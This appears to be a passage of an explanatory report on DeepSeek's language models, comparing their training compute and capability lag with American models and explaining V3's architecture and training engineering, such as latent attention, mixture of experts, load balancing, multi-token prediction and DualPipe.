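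In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that also takes images as input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model uses 8 billion active parameters for each token of a prompt it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The larger figure is better for estimating pre-training compute, because the model has to predict every token during pre-training. With 45 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 4.3e24 FLOP.

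| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 FLOP | 1 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 FLOP | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP | 3.0 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3e24 FLOP | 1.3 |

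The two Flash models are good evidence that DeepSeek's methods kept improving. V4-Flash took less pre-training compute than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek also reported that V4.1-Flash's base model equalled V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the compute. These compute estimates leave out post-training, which has become a larger part of total training compute.

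American training runs are much bigger, though the leading laboratories rarely disclose their compute. If the H100s in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 achieved 35% of their 16-bit peak, GPT-4.5's training run took between 1e26 and 5e26 FLOP, roughly 11 to 50 times as much as V4-Pro took more than a year later. OpenAI's largest runs in 2026 are probably even bigger, since its annual compute budget has grown about sevenfold since 2024.

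DeepSeek stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the compute of a large American run, or less. The ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to DeepSeek's doesn't translate directly into a lag, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and newer models passed it after a different kind of training. When DeepSeek wanted to narrow the remaining gap, it tripled its compute as well as changing its algorithms.

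### Two months behind or eight

Three estimates of V4-Pro's lag behind the best models, all from the same season, differ. DeepSeek judged that it trailed in reasoning by about three to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at only 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index, the smallest in that series. The US government put it at eight months.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how CAISI reached its figure. It tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

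pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI fitted a trend line through the leading American models' scores over time and found that V4-Pro had reached roughly the level of GPT-5, then eight months old.

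The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's results also had it ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and nearly level in graduate-level science. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| CAISI's test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
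|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The questions in the first two benchmarks were not public. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. To check that it was running V4-Pro properly, it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA Diamond.

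CAISI's figure still depends on debatable choices. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one test. It also had to estimate V4-Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. On software and hacking tasks, it gave every model the same token budget, which may penalise a model that needs more tokens to finish. On SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro was almost level with Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's tests (80.6 against 80.8) but five points behind in CAISI's, where both scored lower.

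DeepSeek's lag behind the leading models was probably closer to eight months on unfamiliar tasks and long software work, and three to six months on the mathematics and coding problems it trains for. The private benchmark results in *How far behind are open models?* are consistent with this difference. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence of whether algorithms can replace compute, because a developer can raise a score on a familiar kind of test by training for it.

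### Knowledge and the length of answers

A single figure for the lag also hides differences between kinds of ability. V3 scored 24.9 on SimpleQA, and GPT-4o scored 38.2. Sixteen months later, V4-Pro scored 57.9 on a revised version of the test, well ahead of Opus 4.6 (46.2) and GPT-5.4 (45.3). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 75.6, was far above it. DeepSeek had largely fixed the weakness it acknowledged in V3.2, at least by this measure.

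The two V4 models trained on almost the same amount of text, but V4-Pro has nearly six times as many parameters and took about four times as much compute to train. V4-Flash came within two points of V4-Pro on a standard coding benchmark and within half a point in competition mathematics. On factual questions, V4-Flash scored 34.1, nearly 24 points below V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that a larger model retains more knowledge from pre-training. DeepSeek's savings thus seem to have reduced reasoning ability much less than factual knowledge.

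DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash equals V4-Pro in world knowledge before post-training, with a third as many parameters in its main network. But V4.1-Flash also trained on a third more text and has a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, of which it reads only a few at a time. DeepSeek reported that the model still trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. It also said the model could complete over 95% of real-world tasks, which is hard to compare with other developers' claims.

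Models can also reach the same score with very different amounts of work. DeepSeek made an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, by relaxing the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning. The scores below are from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, with the number of tokens per answer in brackets:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.0 (15,000) | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
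| Codeforces rating | 2708 (22,000) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9 (8,000) | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7 (15,000) | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) |

Speciale matched Gemini in programming contests, but its answers were three and a half times as long. DeepSeek made up for a weaker model by using more compute to answer each question, which no training figure includes. This was not enough on the two tests that rely most on knowledge, where Speciale wrote about twice as much as Gemini and still scored six or seven points lower.

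Token counts don't measure compute exactly, because a larger model uses more compute to produce each token and Google doesn't publish Gemini's size. The price of completing a task is another rough guide to compute. In 2025 NIST found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American equivalent in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek had become more competitive on cost, but prices also reflect each company's profit margin.

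### The gap in late 2026

Most recent estimates cover open models in general. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, once estimated that the best open models trailed the leading models by three months on average. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or eight points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

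Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure from different data. The research organisation METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. The task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

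The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. That gap is closer to CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro than to the general averages.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the spring of 2026, but other Chinese companies have since overtaken DeepSeek. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's models rank below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by this measure DeepSeek is at least three months behind.

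## The model design: attention, experts and multi-token prediction

DeepSeek published V3's design in detail, so outsiders can see which parts save compute and how much was new. V3 is a Transformer, the standard kind of language model since 2017. It represents each token as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, which 61 layers update in turn. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

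DeepSeek had already redesigned both steps for V2, using memory-saving attention and a mixture of experts, and V3 keeps both designs. For V3, DeepSeek also changed how training spreads work evenly across the experts, and it trained the model to predict the next two tokens instead of just the next one.

### Multi-head latent attention

For attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the current one. V3 does this in 128 parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

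A model writes one token at a time, and computing each one requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the model stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip rereads it for every new token. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory access, rather than arithmetic, then becomes the main limit on speed. With a smaller cache, a company can generate text faster and serve more users on each chip.

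If a model has H heads and each key or value has d numbers, ordinary attention caches 2 × H × d numbers per token in every layer. Earlier researchers reduced this by making heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, all the heads share one key and one value, so the cache shrinks to 2 × d numbers per token in every layer. In grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues proposed in 2023, the heads form G groups that each share a key and a value, so the cache holds 2 × G × d.

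Sharing keys and values across attention heads can make a model worse. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek had tried multi-query attention on a 7-billion-parameter model, which struggled with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. Grouped-query attention keeps most of the quality. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists Llama 3 and Mistral's models among those that use it.

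DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values instead. If h is the vector that enters the attention step, the model computes

c = W₁ × h

k = W₂ × c

v = W₃ × c

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices of parameters learned in training. The compressed vector c has 512 numbers. From it the model can work out the keys k and values v for all 128 heads, which would otherwise take up 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers. Only c has to go into the cache. Unlike in multi-query attention, each head still has its own keys and values, because each has its own part of W₂ and W₃.

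Rebuilding every key from c at each step would take a lot of arithmetic, but the model can avoid this by regrouping the multiplication. To compare a query q with a key, the model computes q · (W₂c), which equals (W₂ᵀq) · c. So it can transform the query once and compare the result directly with the stored vectors, as *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) also notes.

Word order complicates this because V3, like many models, marks a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on that position. A rotation between q and W₂ would differ for every pair of positions, so the model could no longer transform the query just once. DeepSeek therefore put the position information in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share and the model stores alongside c.

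With two bytes per number, V3's cache takes up

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 KB per token. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 GB and Llama about 66 GB, most of the 80 GB of memory on an H800.

The new attention accounts for only part of this sevenfold difference. Llama 3.1 405B also needs a larger cache because it has 126 layers, about twice as many as V3. In each layer, it stores 2,048 numbers per token, while V3 stores 576, so the compression accounts for a factor of about 3.6. Ordinary attention with V3's 128 heads would need 4 MB per token, but few developers would build a model this large that way.

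When V3 works directly with the compressed vectors, the chip does more arithmetic, because each head compares 576 numbers per earlier token instead of 192. In exchange, the chip reads less memory, which is worthwhile only because memory is the bottleneck.

Most of the saving comes when serving the model to users. During pre-training, the model processes a whole passage at once and doesn't need to reread a cache for each token. But more efficient generation helps with reinforcement learning, which requires large numbers of answers.

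The evidence that compression doesn't reduce quality comes mainly from DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes multi-head latent attention as comparable in quality to ordinary attention, based on the company's tests of V2 rather than a new ablation. Other developers' interest in the method is some further evidence. Moonshot AI used it in its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) proposed a way to convert existing models to it.

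Most developers, though, kept the older method, grouped-query attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's version needs custom low-level code and a non-standard serving system (*Virtual Head Attention*, 2026).

### DeepSeekMoE

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter for every token, so doubling its size doubles the arithmetic. A mixture of experts avoids this by replacing the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adding a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

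Dai and colleagues trace the mixture-of-experts idea to work by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and others in the early 1990s. Shazeer and colleagues brought it to large language models in 2017, using a type of network that predates the Transformer. Google then applied it to Transformers in GShard, which sends each token to two experts, and Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one.

Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in these designs. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle many unrelated kinds of text. Every expert also needs some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so many of them learn the same things, which wastes parameters.

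DeepSeek addressed the first problem by splitting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them at a time, which leaves the total size and the amount of computation unchanged. With 2 of 16 experts active, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four means 8 of 64 are active, which gives more than 4.4 billion combinations. DeepSeek addressed the second problem by adding shared experts that process every token, so the others can specialise. Dai and colleagues credit an early version of shared experts to Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced them in 2022 for engineering reasons.

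To test the design, DeepSeek trained small models on the same 100 billion tokens and measured their loss on the Pile, a standard collection of text. Lower is better:

| Model | Compute per 2,000 tokens (trillion FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 | 1.808 |
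| Dense, with a feed-forward network 16 times as large | 24.6 | 1.806 |

All the mixture-of-experts models except the enlarged GShard had 2 billion parameters. DeepSeekMoE matched the enlarged GShard with about a quarter less compute. It also came very close to the large dense model, which used all of its parameters on every token and needed almost six times as much compute. But Switch Transformer and GShard had already achieved most of the improvement over the small dense model, and DeepSeek added a further gain.

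Ablations supported both changes. The models improved steadily as DeepSeek divided the experts more finely, and adding a shared expert to GShard helped on most benchmarks. When DeepSeek switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used one more ordinary expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. The trained model depended heavily on its shared expert, but a model trained without one might have performed well. Models with one, two and four shared experts had almost the same loss.

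DeepSeek then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens. It roughly matched Meta's LLaMA2 7B with 39.6% of the compute. Meta trained LLaMA2 on the same amount of text, but used different text. Dai and colleagues attribute their model's lead in mathematics and coding to having more of both in its training data.

The comparison with DeepSeek's own dense 7B model is fairer because both models trained on the same text. The mixture of experts used 40.5% as much compute and did about as well overall. It was better at recalling facts, scoring 64.8 against 59.7 on TriviaQA, but worse on MMLU, scoring 45.0 against 48.2. Dai and colleagues suspected that it was weaker on multiple-choice exams because it had only 0.5 billion attention parameters, compared with the dense model's 2.5 billion. In an early test at 145 billion parameters, the design matched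 a dense 67B model with 28.5% as much compute but again trailed on MMLU.

V3's first three layers are dense, and each of the other 58 has 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert. For each token, the router gives every ordinary expert a score between 0 and 1. It picks the eight with the highest scores, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of the shared expert. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so together they have about 656 billion, or 98% of the model's parameters. A token passes through nine experts in each of these 58 layers, or about 23 billion parameters in total. Most of the other 14 billion parameters used for each token are in attention.

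Of the four techniques, only this one directly reduces the arithmetic of pre-training. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model beat Llama's on most of the benchmarks with a tenth of the compute per token. Better data and other changes also contributed to that result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

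Serving the model also takes less arithmetic, but all the experts have to be in memory even though each token uses few of them. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight H800s. The V3 report acknowledges that the recommended set-up is large enough to burden small teams. Tokens also have to be sent between the chips that hold their experts, and DeepSeek limited each token to four servers to reduce this traffic.

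### Load balancing without an auxiliary loss

Without correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training and becomes more useful, so the router sends it even more. In the worst case, which researchers call routing collapse, most experts learn very little. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips and the other chips must wait for the busiest one to finish.

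GShard and Switch Transformer dealt with this by adding a second term, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimises:

balance loss = α × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives relative to an equal share, Pᵢ is its average score from the router, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is high when the busiest experts also have high scores, so training lowers those scores. But the penalty is unrelated to predicting text, so a large α makes the model worse, while a small α leaves the experts unbalanced.

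*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling the balance separately. Each expert has a bias, a number that starts at zero. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but uses the original score to weight the expert's output. After each training step, the system counts the tokens each expert received. It then lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

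In V3 that amount was 0.001. Suppose a token's score is 0.60 for an overloaded expert and 0.58 for an underloaded one. Each step narrows the gap by 0.002, so after about ten steps similar tokens begin to go to the second expert. DeepSeek froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of pre-training.

By design, the biases depend only on earlier batches. In an older method called expert choice, each expert picks tokens from the current batch, which balances the load perfectly. But whether an expert picks a token can then depend on later tokens in the same text, which gives the model information about the tokens it is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that even a small model could leak 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token.

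Researchers tested the bias method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With an auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in the smaller model received 72% more than an equal share of tokens, averaged over the layers. With biases, the excess fell to 4%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

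The V3 report repeats the comparison at a larger scale. For a model with 229 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens, the bias method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Loss on the Pile improved by about 0.6%, which is roughly the improvement that 13% more compute would bring under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. The same rough conversion gives 5% to 9% for the smaller experiments.

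Another experiment in the V3 report shows that the bias method was not essential to this gain. The auxiliary loss in DeepSeek's comparisons had required balance within each passage of text. DeepSeek also tried one that required balance only across a whole batch of passages:

| Balancing method | Loss, 1B model | Loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss within each passage | 2.258 | 2.085 |
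| Auxiliary loss across the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Biases | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The batch-wide auxiliary loss did exactly as well as the biases. The important factor seems to be how strictly the method enforces balance. If every passage must use all the experts evenly, a page of computer code has to be spread across all of them, and none can specialise in code. If only the batch as a whole has to balance, some experts can handle most of the code and others most of the prose. DeepSeek found more specialisation in a 16-billion-parameter model trained with biases than in one trained with the stricter auxiliary loss.

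V3 also kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within each passage. The bias method gives a slightly better model for the same amount of training computation. Because the load was well balanced, V3 never had to drop tokens, whereas some earlier systems dropped them when an expert received too many.

Other researchers now use the method as a standard point of comparison. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) proposes an alternative to it, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) lists it with the auxiliary loss among the main ways to balance experts.

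### Multi-token prediction

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained models to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Each model had a separate output network for each upcoming token position, and all of these networks worked from the same internal vector. They hoped this training would make models plan further ahead instead of relying on local patterns.

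The results depended on the task and the size of the model. A model with 13 billion parameters that learned to predict four tokens solved 17% more problems on MBPP, a programming benchmark, than an ordinary model of the same size. The method made a model with 0.3 billion parameters worse. It did not improve results on multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped at first but did harm by the time the models had seen 500 billion tokens.

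DeepSeek adopted the idea for V3 but changed how the model makes the extra prediction. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of" and continues with "France is". The main model predicts "France". A small additional module then combines the main model's internal vector with the vector for "France" and predicts "is". In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, the second output network predicts "is" without access to "France". DeepSeek calls its version sequential because each prediction builds on the token before it.

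V3 predicts only one extra token. The module that does this consists of one Transformer layer and a small matrix that combines the two vectors, and it shares its input and output tables with the main model. Its errors count towards the training loss with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that.

Even the sequential arrangement had precedents. Gloeckle and colleagues had tested a "causal" variant, in which each output network builds on the previous one's result, and found no significant improvement over parallel prediction. Unlike DeepSeek's design, theirs did not feed in the actual next token. The V3 report says the design's principle resembles that of EAGLE, a method for speeding up text generation. The report compares models with and without multi-token prediction but doesn't test sequential against parallel prediction, so it provides no evidence that DeepSeek's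 change helped.

For the ablation, DeepSeek added the module to models with 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, then removed it before testing:

| Benchmark | 16B without | 16B with | 229B without | 229B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
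| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

Most scores rose, but the models became hardly any better at predicting ordinary text. The largest gain was nine points on HumanEval, which is only about 15 problems because the benchmark has just 164. The comparison also slightly favours multi-token prediction, because DeepSeek added its module without removing a layer from the main model, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues removed one for each they added. The extra module would add roughly 4% to the arithmetic per token in a model of V3's dimensions. The technique therefore probably helps a model learn more from a given amount of text, especially about code, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

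DeepSeek can discard the multi-token prediction module after training or use it to generate text faster through speculative decoding. The module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess during its next step. If the guess is right, that step yields two tokens instead of one. The V3 report gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90%, so an average step would produce 1.85 to 1.9 tokens. DeepSeek measured a slightly smaller speed-up of 1.8 times because the extra work also takes time.

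Gloeckle and colleagues had already achieved similar results with parallel prediction. Using one extra output network, their 7-billion-parameter models produced 1.87 to 1.94 tokens per step and ran 1.77 to 1.85 times as fast. The models and texts differed, but these figures provide no evidence that the sequential design predicts more accurately.

The speed-up mainly shortens each user's wait and doesn't cut the cost of serving the model by anything close to a factor of 1.8. Zhao and colleagues report that multi-token prediction slightly reduces throughput, the total amount of text the hardware can produce, although checking several tokens together can also make better use of the chips.

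### What was new, and what V4 kept

| Technique | Verdict | Where it helps most | In V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Invented | Serving: less memory | Replaced |
| DeepSeekMoE | Improved | Training and serving: less arithmetic | Kept, with small changes |
| Balancing with biases | Invented, but an adjusted auxiliary loss works as well | Training: a slightly better model | Kept |
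| Multi-token prediction | Adopted and modified | Training: a better model; serving: faster replies | Kept unchanged |

DeepSeek's most original idea, multi-head latent attention, does little to reduce the cost of pre-training. The largest training saving comes from mixtures of experts, which Google had developed years earlier and DeepSeek made more efficient. The design is still DeepSeek's own work in the sense that the company built it from published research and its own experiments, without needing the outputs of a rival's model. But DeepSeek published its methods, so any advantage from them could last only until competitors copied them or found something equally good.

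According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek was still using the same kind of fine-grained and shared experts in 2026, but in V4 it changed the formula for the router's scores and removed the limit on how many servers a token can reach. The first few layers, which were dense in V3, now have experts too. In those layers, a fixed rule rather than a learned one assigns each token to its experts. V4 still balances its experts with biases and a weak auxiliary loss.

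DeepSeek replaced the attention design so that V4 could handle texts of a million tokens. At 70 KB per token, V3's cache for such a text would fill about 70 GB, nearly all the memory of an H800. Multi-head latent attention shrinks each entry in the cache but still stores one per token. V4 combines the entries of neighbouring tokens, so it stores fewer entries. Some of its layers then read only a selection of the combined entries, while others combine more tokens into each entry and read every entry. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of V3.2's cache and 27% of its arithmetic for each new token, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

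## Training on chips with restricted bandwidth

A company can cut its GPU hours by designing a model that needs fewer operations, as DeepSeek did with its mixture of experts. It can also get more operations out of each chip per hour, which was the purpose of most of the engineering in V3's training system. DeepSeek had a particular reason to work on this because a mixture of experts depends heavily on the links between chips, and Nvidia had slowed some of the H800's links to comply with the export rules.

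### What the H800 lacked

In V3's cluster, NVLink joined the eight chips inside each server, and InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres, joined the servers to one another. Nvidia slowed only NVLink, which Zhao and colleagues put at 400 GB per second on the H800, down from 900 on the H100. Those totals count both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200 GB/s, and about 160 in practice. InfiniBand was slower still, at 50 GB/s per chip.

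According to Zhao and colleagues, each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, to compensate for the weaker NVLink. But servers with unrestricted H100s usually have the same eight cards, so the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster were about as fast as those in a typical American cluster of the time.

A mixture of experts puts a heavy load on both kinds of link. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. When a token reaches the layer, its vector must travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results must travel back. Both trips happen again when training works backwards through the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

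Epoch AI worked out how long the traffic could take. Sending each token's vector of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes per number, to eight experts in each of 58 layers comes to

2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

If all of it went over InfiniBand, 2,048 chips receiving 50 GB/s each would need

10²⁰ bytes ÷ (2,048 × 50 GB/s) ≈ 11 days and 7 hours.

This covers only the outward trip in the forward pass. The return trip and both trips in the backward pass bring the total to about 45 days. Epoch AI thought communication could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since it ignores NVLink and everything DeepSeek did to reduce the traffic.

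### Fewer trips between servers

DeepSeek reduced the traffic mainly by sending each token to any given server only once. If a token needs three experts in the same server, one copy crosses InfiniBand, and NVLink then carries it to the three chips. The copy first goes to the chip in the same position in the receiving server as the sending chip in its own server. That chip forwards it at once, so the two kinds of link work at the same time.

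DeepSeek also limited each token to four of the eight servers. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores in every server and picks the four servers with the highest totals. It then chooses the eight highest-scoring experts from those four servers. If the router picked experts at random from the whole layer, each token would need about 5.3 servers on average. The limit therefore cuts InfiniBand traffic by about a quarter, on top of what the single copies save.

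DeepSeek also compressed the tokens it sent to the experts into 8-bit numbers, which halved the amount of data sent in that direction. It kept the returning results at 16 bits because they need more precision. With all these changes, Epoch AI's method gives an estimate of about 17 days of InfiniBand traffic instead of 45.

Even at its reduced speed, NVLink had capacity to spare for delivering tokens to V3's experts, so a faster version would have done little for this part of the training. At 160 GB/s, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it can deliver each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. V3 needs only about two per server. DeepSeek calculated in the V3 report that the model could have used up to 13 experts per token, instead of eight, without increasing communication time.

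Moving the data also uses part of each chip. The H800 has 132 processors, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15%, for communication. Those 20 processors copied data between the two networks, added up the experts' results and converted numbers between formats. DeepSeek wrote this code partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that it would interfere less with the arithmetic on the other processors. DeepSeek still considered this wasteful, because the parts of the 20 processors that multiply matrices sat idle, and it asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

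### DualPipe

Even with less traffic, the chips would have lost a lot of time waiting for data. DeepSeek designed a schedule called DualPipe so that each chip could do arithmetic while data was travelling.

V3 is too large for one chip, so DeepSeek divided its layers into stages and assigned them to 16 groups of chips. This method, called pipeline parallelism, works much like an assembly line. The system splits each batch of text into micro-batches. The first group processes a micro-batch, passes the result to the second group, and starts on the next micro-batch while the second group works. After the last group finishes, the backward pass runs through the groups in reverse. Some groups are idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and empties at the end, and engineers call this idle time the bubble.

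In 1F1B, a common older schedule, each group alternates between one forward and one backward job. A later schedule, ZB1P, splits the backward job into two parts. The first calculates what the previous group needs to continue, and the second calculates how the group's own parameters should change. Other groups don't need the second result to continue, so the group can calculate it when it would otherwise be idle.

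DualPipe keeps this split and feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline at once. Each group then usually has a forward pass to run for one micro-batch and a backward pass for another. While the tokens from one pass travel to their experts, the chips do the computation for the other.

The table below gives the V3 report's formulas for idle time. P is the number of groups, F the time for a forward job, B the time for a full backward job, W the part of B that updates the group's own parameters, and F&B the time for a forward and a backward job run together. The last two columns apply the formulas to an invented example with 16 groups, in which the forward job and each half of the backward job take one unit of arithmetic. In the last column, the forward and backward jobs also take 1.5 units of communication each, which matches V3's 1:1 ratio of arithmetic to communication.

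| Schedule | Idle time | Example without communication | Example with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (P − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 24.5 |

Without communication, DualPipe is hardly better than ZB1P. Its advantage comes from hiding communication, and reducing idle time is only part of that benefit. In the middle of each step, when every group is busy, a forward and a backward job together take three units of time under DualPipe and six if the chips wait for the data. However, the example understates how well the older schedules perform because it assumes that they hide no communication.

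Zhao and colleagues found that each step of the real run took 19.93 seconds, of which the bubble accounted for 2.06 seconds, or about 10%. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with V3 under an older schedule, so it is unknown how much time DualPipe saved.

DualPipe splits the backward job, an idea from the work behind ZB1P, and feeds the pipeline from both ends, an idea from Chimera, a schedule published in 2021. DualPipe's main drawback, also found in Chimera, is that each chip has to store two sets of parameters, one for each direction, as *BitPipe* (2024) notes of Chimera. DeepSeek had room for the second set because it had spread the experts over so many chips that each held only a few.

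The second set of parameters turned out to be unnecessary. Two months after V3's release, Qi, Wan and colleagues pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (2025) that the two halves of the schedule mirror each other. Cutting the schedule in half and folding the line into a V shape gives nearly the same idle time with one set of parameters. The groups must pass twice as much data along the line, but this is small compared with the traffic to the experts. DeepSeek adopted the change and named it DualPipeV.

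### Training with 8-bit numbers

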